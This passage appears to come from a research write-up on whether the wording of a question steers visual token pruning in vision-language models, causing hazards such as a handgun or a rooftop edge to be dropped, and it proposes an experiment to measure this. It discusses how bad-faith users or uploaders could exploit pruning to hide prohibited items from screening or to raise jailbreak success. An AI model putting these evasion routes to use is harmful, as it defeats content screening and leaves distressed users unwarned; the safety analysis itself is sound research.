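| Rug under the dog | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Handgun on a table | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Window | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the user asks what breed the dog is, text-guided pruning keeps the dog and the rug and discards the handgun. If the user asks what is going on in the room, the same method keeps the handgun and the dog. Vision-centric pruning keeps the dog and the handgun for both questions.

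The model can name the breed without the handgun's tokens, so an accuracy benchmark would show no problem. Losing those tokens matters if the model should have mentioned the gun anyway, or if the system reuses the kept tokens for a follow-up question, such as whether the room is safe for a child.

### Who writes the question

Someone who wants forbidden help usually needs the model to read the harmful part of the image, so wording that caused that part to be pruned would not help them. They might benefit from a question that keeps the harmful region and prunes everything around it. If Wang and colleagues are right that harmless background makes LLaVA-1.5 less likely to comply, asking directly about the harmful object could make an attack more likely to work.

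There is an exception when the harm only becomes apparent from the image. *Compositional Unalignment* describes examples in which neither the image nor the question looks harmful alone. In one, a picture of a person looking down from the edge of a high rooftop turns an innocent-sounding question into one about self-harm. If the question doesn't mention the roof, text-guided pruning might discard the part of the image that should change the answer. Someone acting in bad faith gains little from this, since they could leave the image out. The greater risk is that a person in distress, who isn't trying to hide anything, gets a routine answer.

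A user who wants an image described as harmless does gain from hiding part of it. A seller, for example, might want a description that leaves out a prohibited item in a photograph. But an unpruned model might also leave out the item if the question is about something else, and the seller could instead crop the photograph or write the description themselves. Hiding the item is more useful when someone else treats the model's description as an independent check.

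A platform that screens uploads normally writes the question itself. An uploader who controls only the image can't choose the wording, but could still try to manipulate the token ranking through the pixels. If the platform pastes the uploader's caption into the prompt, however, the uploader supplies some of the text that guides pruning.

Ordinary users could also hide part of an image from the model by accident. A blind person who asks an assistant to read a food label might not be told about the lit burner beside it. This is probably the most common case, since it requires no intent and people often ask about one object in a crowded picture.

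### How much the kept tokens change

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from medical imaging. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Photon*, trained a model to prune tokens from three-dimensional scans according to the question. When the question named a different organ, the Jaccard dissimilarity between the kept sets was about 0.52 to 0.69. This measure is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

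where $A$ and $B$ are the two kept sets. If the sets are the same size, those values mean that they share between 47% and 65% of their tokens. For comparison, two random halves of a scan would have a dissimilarity of about 0.67.

The question evidently had a large effect on what Photon pruned, but this may not carry over to photographs, because Photon was trained to prune by question and organs occupy separate parts of a scan. Photon also sets its cutoff for each input, so rewording a question can change how many tokens are kept as well as which ones, whereas most of the methods in the safety studies keep a fixed number.

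*How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between two pruning criteria on LLaVA-1.5, using ordinary photographs. One criterion combines relevance to the question with diversity among the tokens, and the other uses only the summary token's attention in the vision encoder. The two selections shared roughly 59 to 72 tokens, depending on the benchmark, when each kept 128 of the 576, and only about 20 to 26 when each kept 64. Random selection would give overlaps of about 28 and 7.

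The question can account for only part of that difference, because the first criterion also favors tokens that differ from one another. When the paper shows the same photograph with several questions, the text-guided selection moves toward the relevant region, such as a jacket or a player's number, while the vision-centric selection stays on whatever stands out. The paper doesn't report how much the text-guided selections overlap across questions.

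Keeping different visual tokens can change a model's answer. Song, Ham and colleagues compared two versions of their pruning method that each kept 64 tokens, one based only on diversity and one only on attention. On 13.4% of GQA questions, one version was right and the other wrong. Two runs of the attention version that differed only in their stability test disagreed on 2.4%.

### Which words have an effect

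*Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (Wang, Yang and Shen, 2026) maps how well individual words match each part of an image. Words like "oven" and "cat" match small regions, while words like "is" and punctuation marks match the whole image weakly. Prompts contain so many of these weak matches that their sum can outweigh the matches from words that name objects.

A word that matches every region equally adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the ranking, but averaging it in shrinks the gaps between regions. In the living-room example, suppose the scores for the dog question came from the word "dog" alone. The rug leads the handgun by 0.08. Averaging in four words that match everything equally would reduce that lead to 0.016, and slight differences in how well those four words match the two regions could then reverse the order. A paraphrase could therefore change which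 tokens near the cutoff are kept.

To reduce this noise, Wang, Yang and Shen drop the words whose matches are most evenly spread, then combine the remaining word scores with a score for the whole prompt. With 128 tokens, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 68.5 on five benchmarks using both scores, against 68.1 using only the whole-prompt score and 67.7 using only the word scores. So the choice of words made little difference to average accuracy, though it could still matter for a small object that few benchmark questions ask about.

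Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ResPrune*, use only the nouns. An image token's relevance $r$ is its best match with any noun in the question, and the method picks tokens one at a time by the score

$$E \cdot r^{\alpha}$$

where $E$ measures how much the token adds to what the kept tokens already represent. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the influence of the text. It is 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.3 for Qwen2.5-VL, so an image token that matches a noun twice as well has its score multiplied by about 1.7 on LLaVA-1.5 but only 1.2 on Qwen2.5-VL.

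ResPrune compares image tokens with vectors for the nouns in the question, and these vectors don't depend on the rest of the sentence. It should therefore keep exactly the same tokens when a paraphrase leaves the nouns unchanged, such as when a polite request is made blunt. Replacing a noun with a synonym could change the selection. If the question has no nouns, ResPrune uses the image alone.

Text relevance works badly as the only criterion for choosing which tokens to keep. With 128 visual tokens, LLaVA-1.5 kept 98.4% of its full-token performance under ResPrune, 96.6% when ResPrune didn't use the text, and 82.4% when it used only text relevance. The model's score on TextVQA, which depends on reading text in images, was 57.8 with the complete method and 25.4 with relevance alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar drop at a 90% pruning rate, where relevance alone lowered the model's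 TextVQA score from 39.5 to 11.6 and adding diverse tokens raised it to 33.0.

Developers therefore have a good reason to reserve part of the quota for the rest of the scene, which limits how much the wording of a question can affect what is pruned. CoverPruner, the method in *Who Speaks for the Pruned?* (2026), keeps more tokens on the objects named in the question but still covers their surroundings. Under such a method, a large object would probably keep at least a few tokens, but a handgun that fills two or three patches might not.

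### When the text is a poor guide

Naming an object in the question doesn't always protect its image tokens from pruning. In models that use the common CLIP vision encoder, such as LLaVA-1.5, background tokens often match the question better than tokens showing the object it asks about, so Song, Ham and colleagues reverse the sign of the similarity score for these models. Without this correction, asking about the handgun might make pruning more likely to remove it.

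In methods that rely on attention inside the language model, the bias toward the bottom of the picture can outweigh the wording of the question. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show examples in *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment*, where pruning after the second layer favored the bottom of the picture whatever the question was. Pruning in later stages followed the question better, but not reliably. It kept a wallet when the question was whether the wallet was open, but lost a blue umbrella when the question was about the umbrella.

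Xu and colleagues also replaced the text-guided score in PyramidDrop with attention among the image tokens, leaving the layers and pruning rates unchanged. This change made LLaVA-1.5 more accurate on all four benchmarks with an average of 192 tokens kept, and the advantage generally grew as the number fell to 64. Text did help in ResPrune, but that method compares words and image tokens before they enter the language model, which avoids the bias toward the bottom of the picture, and it uses the text only to adjust another score.

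According to Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, this positional bias weakens after about the tenth layer of LLaVA-1.5. The wording of a question may therefore affect FastV's selection more in the middle layers than at layer 2. But by the middle layers, the text tokens have already absorbed some of the image, so pruning the handgun's tokens there would hide less from the model. Nobody seems to have measured at which layer a question's wording could lead pruning to hide the most.

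The words that guide pruning also vary by layer. Using 1,000 TextVQA examples on LLaVA-1.5, *AdaptInfer* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identified the 20% of each prompt's tokens that received the most attention from the rest of the prompt. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the top 20 at the first layer and the top 20 at layer 24 would share only about six tokens, compared with four by chance. A word that influences pruning early on may therefore have little influence later. The experiment compared words, so it doesn't show how much the kept image tokens changed.

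The parts of the image a model needs can change while it writes the answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?*, found that a model working through a visual math problem often moves its attention to new regions, which rarely happens with simple questions. The more often its attention moved, the less often the pruning method FastV preserved a correct answer. A model judging whether a workshop is safe might move its attention in a similar way, from the machine to the guard to the cable on the floor. A question that mentions only the machine could cause pruning to discard the cable's tokens before the model checks the cable.

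Kim and colleagues' remedy stores the discarded tokens and swaps some back in when attention shifts. It might help with the cable, but it detects shifts only from attention to the kept tokens. If nothing in those tokens indicates that something else in the picture matters, the swap may never happen.

### What existing benchmarks leave out

The threat is plausible, but a limited search of research papers found no experiment that fixes the image, varies only the wording and measures how pruning changes refusal or reporting.

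*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* comes closest to testing whether wording affects pruning, with a dataset of 226 pairs that keep the same image and change the question from harmful to harmless. But the study compresses the model's weights rather than pruning image tokens, and a model should answer the two questions differently anyway. A change in refusals between them therefore wouldn't show that the wording had affected which image tokens were kept.

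The jailbreak benchmarks do not isolate the effect of wording on pruning. FigStep uses the same text prompt with every image, and MM-SafetyBench varies the question and the image together. JailBreakV-28K includes many text jailbreaks, but changing the jailbreak changes the attack as well as the ranking of image tokens, and the new wording could affect compliance even if no image tokens were pruned.

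Comparing text-guided with vision-centric methods doesn't isolate the effect of wording either. The methods also differ in how they score tokens and where they prune, and the gap between them in Wang and colleagues' results is small.

### A test that would isolate wording

The main difficulty is that a new question changes both which tokens are kept and what the model should say. A test can separate these effects by using one question to choose the tokens and another for the model to answer. For example, the model could always answer "What hazards are visible in this picture?" while the pruning method chooses tokens using a question about the dog, the room or something that isn't in the picture. If the model's answer changed, the difference would have to come from the kept tokens.

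Pruning with one question and then asking another is easy with ResPrune and ZSPAPRUNE, which choose tokens before the language model starts. With FastV, researchers would run the model once on the pruning question, record which tokens were kept, and keep the same ones in a second run with the hazard question. The second run should prune at the same layer, so that the text can draw on the full image for the same number of layers in both runs.

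Each image would need a labeled harmful region and a harmless twin, such as the same room with a remote control in place of the handgun. The regions should vary in size. For each image, researchers could write several kinds of pruning question:

| Question used for pruning | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| Asks about the whole scene | How well the model reports hazards when the wording is neutral |
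| Paraphrase with the same nouns | Whether small changes in phrasing matter |
| Paraphrase with different nouns | Whether the choice of nouns matters |
| Asks about a harmless object in the picture | Whether a narrow question hides the hazard |
| Asks about something not in the picture | What happens when the text gives no useful guidance |

For every pair of questions, the researchers should report the overlap between the kept sets and the share of harmful patches that were kept. They should also report the harmful omission rate and the number of false alarms on the harmless twins. If the harmful patches were pruned but the model still reported the hazard, the text or neighboring tokens had probably already absorbed enough information. If the patches were kept but the model missed the hazard, the loss of surrounding context might be the cause.

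Changing only the pruning question should have no effect under full-token inference or vision-centric pruning, so these runs would check that the experiment works. They matter more in a second version of the test, where the model answers the same question that guides pruning, as in normal use. Suppose that switching from a question about the whole scene to one about the dog raises the omission rate from 20% to 70% under text-guided pruning and from 18% to 55% under vision-centric pruning. Asking about the dog would then account for 37 of the 50 points, leaving 13 for the effect of wording on pruning. Some of those 13 points could come from other differences between the methods, so the best vision-centric control would be the same method with its text guidance switched off, which ResPrune allows.

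Refusal needs a separate test, in which researchers would give the model the same harmful request and image each time but use different harmless questions to select the visual tokens. They would measure the attack success rate and the harmless output rate on the same answers, and check whether the model could still read the request.

The test should cover several pruning rates and both early and middle layers, since the influence of the words seems to depend on the rate and the layer. As a simple remedy, it could also reserve part of the quota for tokens that match a fixed question about hazards, whatever the user asks. On CLIP-based models, this matching would need the same sign correction, or the reserved tokens might mostly show background.
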